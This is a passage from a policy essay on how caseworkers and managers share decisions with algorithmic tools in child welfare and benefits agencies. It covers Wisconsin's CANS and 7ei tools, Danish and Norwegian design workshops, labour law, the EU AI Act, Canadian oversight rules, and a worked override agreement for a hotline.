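Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, compare two tools used by the same staff under the same leaders at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that handles child-welfare cases under contract to the state. Over two years, Saxena attended 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 people, most of them experienced.

The state requires the agency to use an algorithm based on an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS. A caseworker rates a child on 104 items, using information from the foster parents. The designers of CANS meant it to help people share information and plan a child's care. Policymakers then reused the ratings for the algorithm, which determines which mental-health services a child should get, which of five levels of foster home is suitable, and how much the state pays the foster parents.

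Staff distrusted the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment, and 80 percent of those interviewed thought it had harmed their practice. CANS rates a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, so it did not account for problems that staff could predict. One child became so severely depressed every holiday season that a foster parent had to stop working, so staff raised the child's ratings in advance. A therapist explained that children often behave worse when therapy begins, as they start to face what happened to them. CANS would record this as deterioration.

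The payments made matters worse because the rate falls as a child improves, so foster parents lose income for doing their job well. Good foster homes are scarce, and moving a child again can be harmful. Caseworkers therefore exaggerated children's needs to keep the payments up, and experienced workers taught new ones how to do it without attracting attention. Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra effort people make to get a badly fitting system to function. A programme director defended the practice as interpreting policy, which Lipsky thought frontline workers had always done.

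The agency developed the other tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), itself. It is based on trauma-informed care, an approach that considers how past trauma affects a child's behaviour. A team discusses a case and scores it in seven areas, including the child's relationships and how much support the caregivers have. The tool then tracks how the scores change. If one starts to fall, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do.

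Leaders put a lot of money and time into this tool. They paid for continuing training and specialist supervision, and set up regular meetings where experienced colleagues advised the caseworkers. They trained only one person in each team to do the scoring, so that the others could concentrate on the discussion. Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, an overview of the dissertation that includes this fieldwork, also stresses how much the useful tool depended on leaders' investment. Three-quarters of interviewees said that decisions at the agency began with 7ei.

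Staff welcomed one tool and worked around the other in the same workplace, so a generally respectful culture can't explain the difference. The investment might explain it, but so might other differences between the tools. The agency chose 7ei but was required to use CANS, and only CANS controls money.

More importantly for decision-making, a risk score can contradict the judgement of the people who see it, because it draws on patterns in thousands of other cases, whereas the scores in 7ei come from the team itself. 7ei can show that a case has been getting worse for months, which a busy team might miss, but it offers no independent judgement for the team to accept or reject. Staff may like it partly for that reason. Their approval shows that a well-supported tool can improve a discussion, but it is little evidence of whether people who feel respected will take a prediction seriously when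 they disagree with it.

Saxena and Guha report that 7ei led to better outcomes, but they rely on staff's accounts for this. Participants also described its limits. A family could complete all the recommended treatment and make the home safe, and the district attorney's office might still oppose returning the children because of the parents' past.

Wisconsin's experience with CANS also gives some support to Allegheny's decision to tell its screeners so little. Wisconsin caseworkers could see every item that affected the result and used that knowledge to change it. But they entered the ratings themselves and had a strong reason to adjust them, while Allegheny's tool takes most of its data from existing records. Openness seems riskier when staff can alter more of the data and when they or their clients stand to gain more from doing so.

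### What valuing expertise involves

In these cases, an agency's respect for its workers' expertise depends on what the workers are allowed to do, what they know about the tool, and what happens to them afterwards.

| Setting | Room to depart from the tool | Training | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Little | None for local staff | Felt strong pressure to follow it |
| Amsterdam | Considerable | Specialists built up experience with it | Added their own knowledge |
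| Allegheny County | Formally yes, but managers tracked overrides | Brief, on how to run it | Sometimes agreed against their judgement |
| Douglas County | Yes | Three hours | Rarely changed a decision |
| Wisconsin, CANS | Little | Certification in the assessment | Altered the ratings |
| Wisconsin, 7ei | It makes no recommendation | Continuing | Used it to organise discussions |

When an agency lets workers depart from the tool, managers have to honor that permission, and in Allegheny they didn't always. The clearest sign that the permission is real is probably what happened to the last few workers who used it. Even sincere permission may not change much at first. Jacobsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Swedish benefits agency let caseworkers decide for themselves how to work. The caseworkers felt more independent, but some used their freedom to follow the agency's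 rules more closely.

Agencies can easily train workers without preparing them to use a tool well. Wisconsin certified its caseworkers to carry out the CANS assessment but didn't prepare them for a recommendation that made no sense for the child. Douglas County gave its staff three hours of training, and some were still unsure what a score meant. Useful training would cover what goes into the score and how often children with each score are later removed from their homes. It would also let people practise on cases where the tool misleads, as the county in Grimon and Mills's trial did, and on cases where experienced staff had been wrong and the tool had been right. None of the agencies in this fieldwork seems to have offered practice on the second kind of case, which a confident team needs most.

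The Wisconsin agency's planning meetings lasted between an hour and an hour and a half for each case, compared with 12 minutes in Douglas County. A hotline can't spend that long on every case, because reports keep coming and a child may be in immediate danger. It could save longer discussions for cases where staff disagree with each other or with the score. The Colorado trial found nearly all of its benefit in complicated cases, so extra time would probably help most there.

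Workers also need somewhere to report errors and someone who will reply, even if the reply disagrees with them. A screener benefits from learning that a score was high because of a recent report she had overlooked, provided that the person answering considered whether she might be right. If ten people report the same fault, someone should have the authority to change the tool. The Wisconsin agency had a particular problem because it had to record its cases in the state's data system but couldn't download the data to examine its own practice.

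Saxena and Guha point out that caseworkers must answer for bad outcomes even when an algorithm has taken over part of the decision. In Allegheny, only departures from the rule drew attention, so following it was safer for a worker's career, whatever it meant for the family. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". To assign blame fairly, agencies would have to judge people by what they could have known at the time, and treat mistakes made by following the tool the same as mistakes made by overriding it. If a threshold sends investigators to families who don't need them, the person who set the threshold should have to explain the mistake, since neither the worker nor the software is responsible for it.

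These conditions depend on one another. Workers who have permission but no training can act on wrong theories about the tool. Inviting them to report errors is pointless if the reports count against them. But the list comes from what workers said they lacked and from a few agencies where things went better. No study here measured whether agencies that met more of these conditions made better decisions about families.

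### When deference protects bad habits

An agency can also respect its workers' expertise so much that nobody checks their decisions. In Waardenburg's study, intelligence officers replaced an algorithm's predictions with their own judgement, and their managers couldn't tell whether this was an improvement. Managers who valued the officers' expertise would have been pleased with the result whether or not it was better.

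Some habits in these offices deserve a challenge. In Douglas County, caseworkers trusted statements from police and health workers but repeatedly doubted those of young children. They may be right that young children are unreliable witnesses, but a child may be the only person besides the abuser who knows about the abuse, or the only one willing to speak, and a team that closes such a report may never find out that it was wrong. In Allegheny, a supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the extra work. Workload is a legitimate concern, but an override based on it shouldn't get the deference due to expertise, because it doesn't draw on knowledge about the family.

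The Wisconsin caseworkers who exaggerated children's needs were mostly trying to keep those children in stable homes. But their adjustments sent some children to therapy they didn't need, at the expense of an underfunded system, and made the records useless for tracking how the children were doing. Saxena and Guha also cite an earlier study in which therapists were more likely than caseworkers to identify mental-health needs using CANS. Both groups could describe their ratings as professional judgement. Therapists have the medical training, but they also earn money from treating the needs they find, while caseworkers have to arrange appointments for any they find.

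Many workers may also have limited expertise to defer to. Saxena and Guha note that most case managers in this field leave within two years, which is about as long as it takes to learn the job. They deliberately interviewed people who had stayed, so their study is better evidence of what experienced staff can do than of who handles a typical case. A rule that forces a second look may help a new screener but could irritate a colleague with ten years' experience. An agency might reasonably give them different amounts of freedom if it had evidence that experience improved their overrides.

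One way to tell knowledge from habit is to look at the kind of reason a worker gives. A supervisor can confirm "The father is in jail" in minutes, and if it is true, the worker's decision should usually stand. "This doesn't feel like a 19" might come from long experience or from having closed many similar reports without learning what happened next. An agency could let the worker act on the first kind of reason at once. For the second, it could ask a colleague who hasn't seen her decision to read the same file. It should also do this for some cases where the worker and the tool agree, because nobody in Douglas County questioned those.

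## Agreements, rules and surveys: how roles are negotiated

A worker who disagrees with a risk score can change the decision in one case. To change what the tool predicts or who has to justify a disagreement, workers usually need a say before the agency decides. They can get it through design workshops, their unions or the law.

### Design workshops

In October 2019, researchers and the Danish Association of Social Workers asked roughly 35 caseworkers which decisions they would share with an algorithm. Nine or ten of them had worked in job centres (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021, *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*). The caseworkers discussed a fictional client, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression who gradually becomes unable to take a job. Then they voted on four decisions in the case.

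| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to switch to an easier internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The caseworkers clearly preferred advice to automation, although at least a third of those in the room don't appear in the counts.

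The caseworkers mostly wanted advice that would help them persuade other people. The job centre pays for medical records and a manager has to approve the expense, so an algorithm's recommendation would strengthen the caseworker's request. One caseworker imagined telling a client that most people in the same situation had benefited from a particular programme. Another would have liked a reminder that a client had failed to complete nine internships, but didn't want the system to archive it, because the decision was still his to make.

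Denmark's labour-market agency had instead built a tool that predicts which newly unemployed people are likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and that neither they nor their clients could see its value. The caseworkers had asked for help with the next step in a case, but the tool estimates how the case will end. This is only one tool, so the mismatch may not be typical of what developers propose.

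An agency shouldn't simply build what workers ask for, either. Workers who want advice to help them win an argument will probably cite it only when it supports them, much as Douglas County's teams questioned only the scores they disliked.

The votes were also a poor guide to the work. Nine people would have let an algorithm decide when to request medical records, which seemed routine. But in later interviews, caseworkers explained that some clients take the request as a sign of distrust, so asking at the wrong time can damage the relationship. A developer who had attended only the workshop might have automated a decision that needs tact. Watching caseworkers handle real cases after the vote would be an easy way to avoid this mistake.

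Norway's welfare administration, NAV, involved caseworkers in its project to automate part of a benefit for parents who miss work to care for sick children (Geirbo and Røste, 2023, *Talking About Algorithms*). The system applies fixed rules, such as whether the parent applied in time, and stops at certain points for a caseworker to act. NAV released some caseworkers from their normal duties to join the project. The rest could post questions and problems online, which the project team discussed.

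The developers made the algorithm easier to discuss by using the caseworkers' vocabulary and drawing decision trees that showed which criterion led to a rejection. Caseworkers didn't have to learn programming. One product manager compared the system to a telephone, which people can use without knowing what is inside it.

These conversations also exposed problems in the law. One developer found rules that cancelled each other out, and it was unclear how to measure the working time lost by someone who had no job. Somebody has to resolve such questions before the software can run. Geirbo and Røste warn that if a programmer does it alone, discretion passes from caseworkers to programmers without anyone noticing or recording it. Caseworkers also found that the first version gave them no way to correct mistakes in an application, so NAV added one.

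Participation did not prevent hurt feelings. Some experienced caseworkers, whom everyone used to ask for advice, now had to ask newer colleagues how the system worked. Others took the automation as a sign that NAV no longer trusted them. Geirbo and Røste interviewed only five people, some of them developers describing how caseworkers felt. Their study is good evidence that caseworkers can find faults that developers miss, but it can't show whether benefit decisions improved because it did not measure their quality.

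### Collective bargaining

Managers can ignore the results of a workshop, but a collective agreement binds them. What a union can bargain over depends partly on the law, and recent laws protect jobs more clearly than they protect workers' judgement.

New York State's Senate Bill 822, which became law in 2025, requires state agencies to publish an inventory of their automated decision tools. It also bars agencies from using AI to displace employees or to weaken their rights under existing collective agreements. A union can learn from the inventory that a tool exists, though perhaps only after the agency has chosen it. Consultation still depends on existing agreements. These protections do not specify when a caseworker may depart from a score, or what happens to one who does.

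Washington State's law on bargaining with state employees has left decisions about the use of technology to management. House Bill 1622, which legislators considered in 2025 but did not pass that year, would require public employers to bargain over AI that affects pay or performance evaluations. Under the bill, a hotline screener's union could negotiate over whether managers count her overrides in her evaluation, but it might have no right to negotiate if they showed her a score without changing how they evaluated her.

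The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before making them subject to a high-risk system. A caseworker who uses an algorithm's score about families may not count as subject to the system. The Act also allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so trade unions in Europe could negotiate stronger protections.

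Protecting jobs does not determine what people will do in them. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles in the UK Civil Service. In its proposals, administration fell from 30.0 to 24.6 percent of working time, while assurance work, which includes reviewing AI output, rose from 8.7 to 14.5 percent. When asked to redesign 80 teams with fewer staff, the model removed junior and middle-ranking posts.

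The Civil Service has not adopted these proposals, and managers might design the jobs quite differently. But the proposals suggest two concerns a union could raise besides redundancies. Its members could keep their posts but spend much more of the day checking a machine's work, and an agency that stops hiring juniors may run short of experienced people to do the checking.

Bargaining has its own weakness, because the families affected by the decisions take no part in it. A union has good reason to protect members who override a tool, and a manager may agree to broad protection because it is cheaper than a pay rise. Neither of them suffers when an override causes harm. An agreement should therefore protect workers who override a tool but still allow their decisions to be reviewed.

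### What the law asks of human overseers

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes some uses in policing and education, as well as systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A tool that assesses benefit claims clearly fits that description, but a child-protection score fits it less obviously.

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor how it works, and disregard or reverse its output. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output, according to the text on law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations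 of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

Those four requirements come close to what workers in Allegheny said they lacked. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, because a screener may know about it and still follow a doubtful score when the queue is long or her manager counts overrides. The provider can add an on-screen warning, but only the agency can shorten the queue or stop counting overrides. A regulator could decide that "necessary support" covers workloads, though the Act sets no limit on them.

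The Act also singles out only one misuse of advice, which is relying on it too much. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight, and Douglas County's teams usually dismissed scores they disagreed with. Training only against over-reliance could make such people worse at using the tool.

The duties on overseers do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

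Public authorities may have even longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use when the new rules take effect need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. An agency that installs a benefits tool this winter could therefore run it for more than three years before these duties apply.

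Canada has regulated its federal government's automated decisions since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers effects on people's rights, fairness and accountability (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences*). When the impact is high, a person must make the final decision. The directive gives more detail than the European rules on when a person must decide but less on what the overseer needs, and a hotline has to settle both questions.

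### Can requiring human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly can't do. They follow bad advice and override good advice. A promise of human oversight can still reassure legislators and the public, who then let an agency adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the worker who was supposed to catch the error.

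Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it must justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to publish its case and win approval through a democratic process.

Evidence from British local government offers some support for the point about blame. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI, many of them concerned with services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lacked the authority or ability to act. But these are the opinions of a small sample recruited partly through professional networks, and the study did not trace who took the blame in actual cases.

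Oversight sometimes works, however. One interviewee described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary's meaning was completely different. If she hadn't read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. Allegheny's screeners also caught some of the faulty scores, though far from all. Both examples are consistent with Green's objection, which is to relying on such catches without first finding out how often people make them.

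Keeping a person in the process may also be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy. A family can explain its situation to a caseworker, who can give reasons in return and be persuaded by the family's. Even if caseworkers were shown to seldom correct the tool, that conversation would still have some value, but agencies could not justify presenting it as a safety check.

A harder problem for Green is that his alternative may not work any better. It depends on agencies documenting their case honestly and publicly, and Canada's experience with a similar approach is discouraging. Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated government tools in which only 4 percent had a published government assessment. A legislature that replaced its oversight rules with prior approval might lose the oversight without gaining effective prior approval.

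If the agency would have bought the tool without the rule, even an unreliable human check may prevent some harm. But if the tool was approved because a human check was promised, the check is partly responsible for the tool's mistakes. Northampton and the unnamed Colorado county tested their arrangements in randomised trials. The results came after adoption, so the trials fall short of Green's standard, but most agencies have done far less.

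### Rules on paper and work in practice

Rules have little effect if workers don't know about them. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. In the EU, 65 percent used generative AI at work but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI, so many workers had evidently decided for themselves how to divide their work with it.

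Among frontline workers, 71 percent used generative AI, compared with 64 percent of their colleagues, a difference the researchers elsewhere describe as not significant. Frontline workers knew less about the guidelines, however. They mainly used AI for emails, documents and reports, and direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a document could be a summary of a family's file, where an error can change a decision.

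Even the low awareness figures may be too high. Only 8 percent of British respondents said they knew of the UK government's framework for generative AI, but 9 percent of American respondents said the same, though they had much less reason to have heard of it. This suggests that some people ticked the box without recognising the name.

The survey has other limits. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and probably use technology more than their colleagues. The questionnaire was in English in every country, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. Only 188 respondents worked in social welfare and housing, where generative AI use was lowest, at 49 percent. The survey took place in March 2025, so current use may well be higher.

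The British interviews help explain why guidance fails to reach people. One person told Lyu and colleagues that their organisation's policy on AI was "long winded", full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Others described council staff secretly pasting case notes into public chatbots. Official caution can add to the problem, because staff without an approved tool may use an unapproved one. An agency could negotiate carefully over its risk score and still overlook the chatbot its screeners use to summarise calls.

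Canada's public register of federal systems contains little information about how agencies divide work between staff and software. Das and colleagues examined all 409 systems in the register, which the government released in November 2025. About 86 percent are for government employees. The entries describe what the software does and how much time it should save, but they rarely explain how staff learn to use it, how often it is wrong, or what workers may do when they disagree with it.

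One entry describes a border-agency tool that searches for matches to a traveller's name and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry doesn't make clear whether the officer considers a match before deciding what to do or the match automatically triggers a check. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it shows neither who has formal authority nor who has real authority.

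Das and colleagues studied only what agencies reported in the register. The border agency, for example, may train its officers thoroughly and have clear rules on matches but not mention either there. One researcher did the initial coding of the entries, and the team settled disagreements by discussion, so another team might have classified some entries differently. The register may also omit some systems. Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa applications, does not appear under that name.

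A register could fix some of this with a few more fields, such as who makes the final decision, whether workers must give a reason or get approval to depart from the output, and when the agency last tested the arrangement. An agency that couldn't fill them in would find gaps in what it knows about its own arrangement.

### A worked agreement for a hotline desk

Suppose a county's child-protection hotline is about to introduce a risk score like Allegheny's, and its managers and the screeners' union want to agree on roles first. They begin by listing the subtasks and provisionally assigning each one.

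| Subtask | Who does it at first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question the caller | Screener | Judgement |
| Summarise the family's records | Software drafts, screener checks | Limited evidence |
| Check whether the law requires an investigation | Screener, with a checklist | Legal duty |
| Estimate long-term risk from the records | Tool | Evidence |
| Assess immediate danger | Screener | Some evidence |
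| Decide whether to investigate | Screener recommends, supervisor decides | Judgement |
| Explain the decision to the family | Supervisor | Judgement |

The fourth row is based on evidence that scores like these separate families with very different chances of later placement. The fifth is based mainly on the fact that the tool has almost no information about the current call. The second row is less certain. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency and found that language models could flag progress towards a family's goals in case notes but missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise. They used Llama 3.1, a fairly old model. Newer software might do better, so the county should test whatever it intends to buy.

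Next, the county tests whether the screeners or the tool makes better recommendations. For three months, each screener records a recommendation before seeing the tool's score. For this test only, a score of 15 or more counts as a recommendation to investigate. A panel of experienced caseworkers then reads 300 of the files without knowing what either the screener or the tool recommended.

Suppose the screener and the tool disagree on 90 of these reports, and the panel sides with the screener on 52. That is 58 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be from 48 to 67 percent. The county would learn more by breaking the disagreements down by type of report.

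| Disagreements | Panel sides with screener | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 truancy reports | 24 (80%) | 63–90% |
| 60 other reports | 28 (47%) | 35–59% |

The screeners are clearly better on truancy reports. On the other reports, the county can't tell who is better and would need several hundred more disagreements to detect a modest difference. It should also choose the categories before looking at the results, because with enough categories, at least one will favour one side by chance. The reason for measuring is the evidence that overall accuracy is a poor basis for dividing work. Treating the panel's opinion as the right answer is a judgement, so the county should later compare that opinion with what happened to the children.

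The override rule follows from these results. On truancy reports, screeners can depart from the score without approval. On other reports, when a screener disagrees with the score, a colleague reads the file without seeing either recommendation, and the supervisor then decides. The rule is the same whether the screener wants to investigate or close the report. Screeners don't have to wait for a second reading if they suspect immediate danger or the law requires an investigation. If a second reading takes 15 minutes, the 60 disagreements in every 300 reports would take 15 hours, which managers have to include in the staffing plan.

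No trial has tested this rule, so both the rule and the weight it gives to each kind of error rest largely on judgement. An override is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it risks, and the county's leaders have to decide how many needless investigations they would accept to find one child in danger. They should write that figure down and sign it, so that screeners do not have to answer for the leaders' choice.

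The parties also have to agree on when people see the score. The two Colorado counties did this differently, and nobody has compared their approaches directly. On this desk, the screener records her own view before seeing the score, and then she and the supervisor both see it before they discuss the report. This way the log has her independent judgement, and the score can still influence the discussion. This order is a guess based on two counties, and the desk could test it by varying the order at random.

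The log holds the screener's first recommendation, the score, the final decision, a one-sentence reason for any disagreement and the eventual outcome. It also includes a random sample of cases where the screener agreed with the score. To avoid the image concerns that Almog found, an analyst outside the screeners' chain of command keeps the log and gives managers only group figures. Screeners need a record to learn which of their overrides were right, though the Danish caseworker who wanted no archive at all would object even with these protections. The agreement should also state that a court or an official inquiry might obtain the log, because promising secrecy that the county can't guarantee would do more damage than making no promise.

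The next clause protects good-faith overrides. An override counts as good faith if the screener gave an honest reason before anyone knew the outcome, used the information she had and met her legal duties. The county can't discipline her because such an override turned out badly or because she has made many of them. The same protection covers a screener who followed a score that proved wrong. It does not cover discrimination or invented facts, and a manager can still reverse the decision or offer training. Allegheny's workers sometimes agreed with scores against their own judgement because managers were watching. The clause is meant to address this problem, though a written promise may not change their behaviour.

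Finally, the agreement sets a review date. Evidence supports measuring strengths again, because they change with the staff and the software, but the interval is a judgement. Six months is reasonable for the first review and a year after that, with an extra review whenever the developer changes the model. Screeners, managers, the analyst and the union attend, along with a parent who has been through an investigation, because neither side of the agreement represents families. If the county misses the date, screeners may ignore the score without a second reading until the review takes place, which gives managers a reason to hold it on time.
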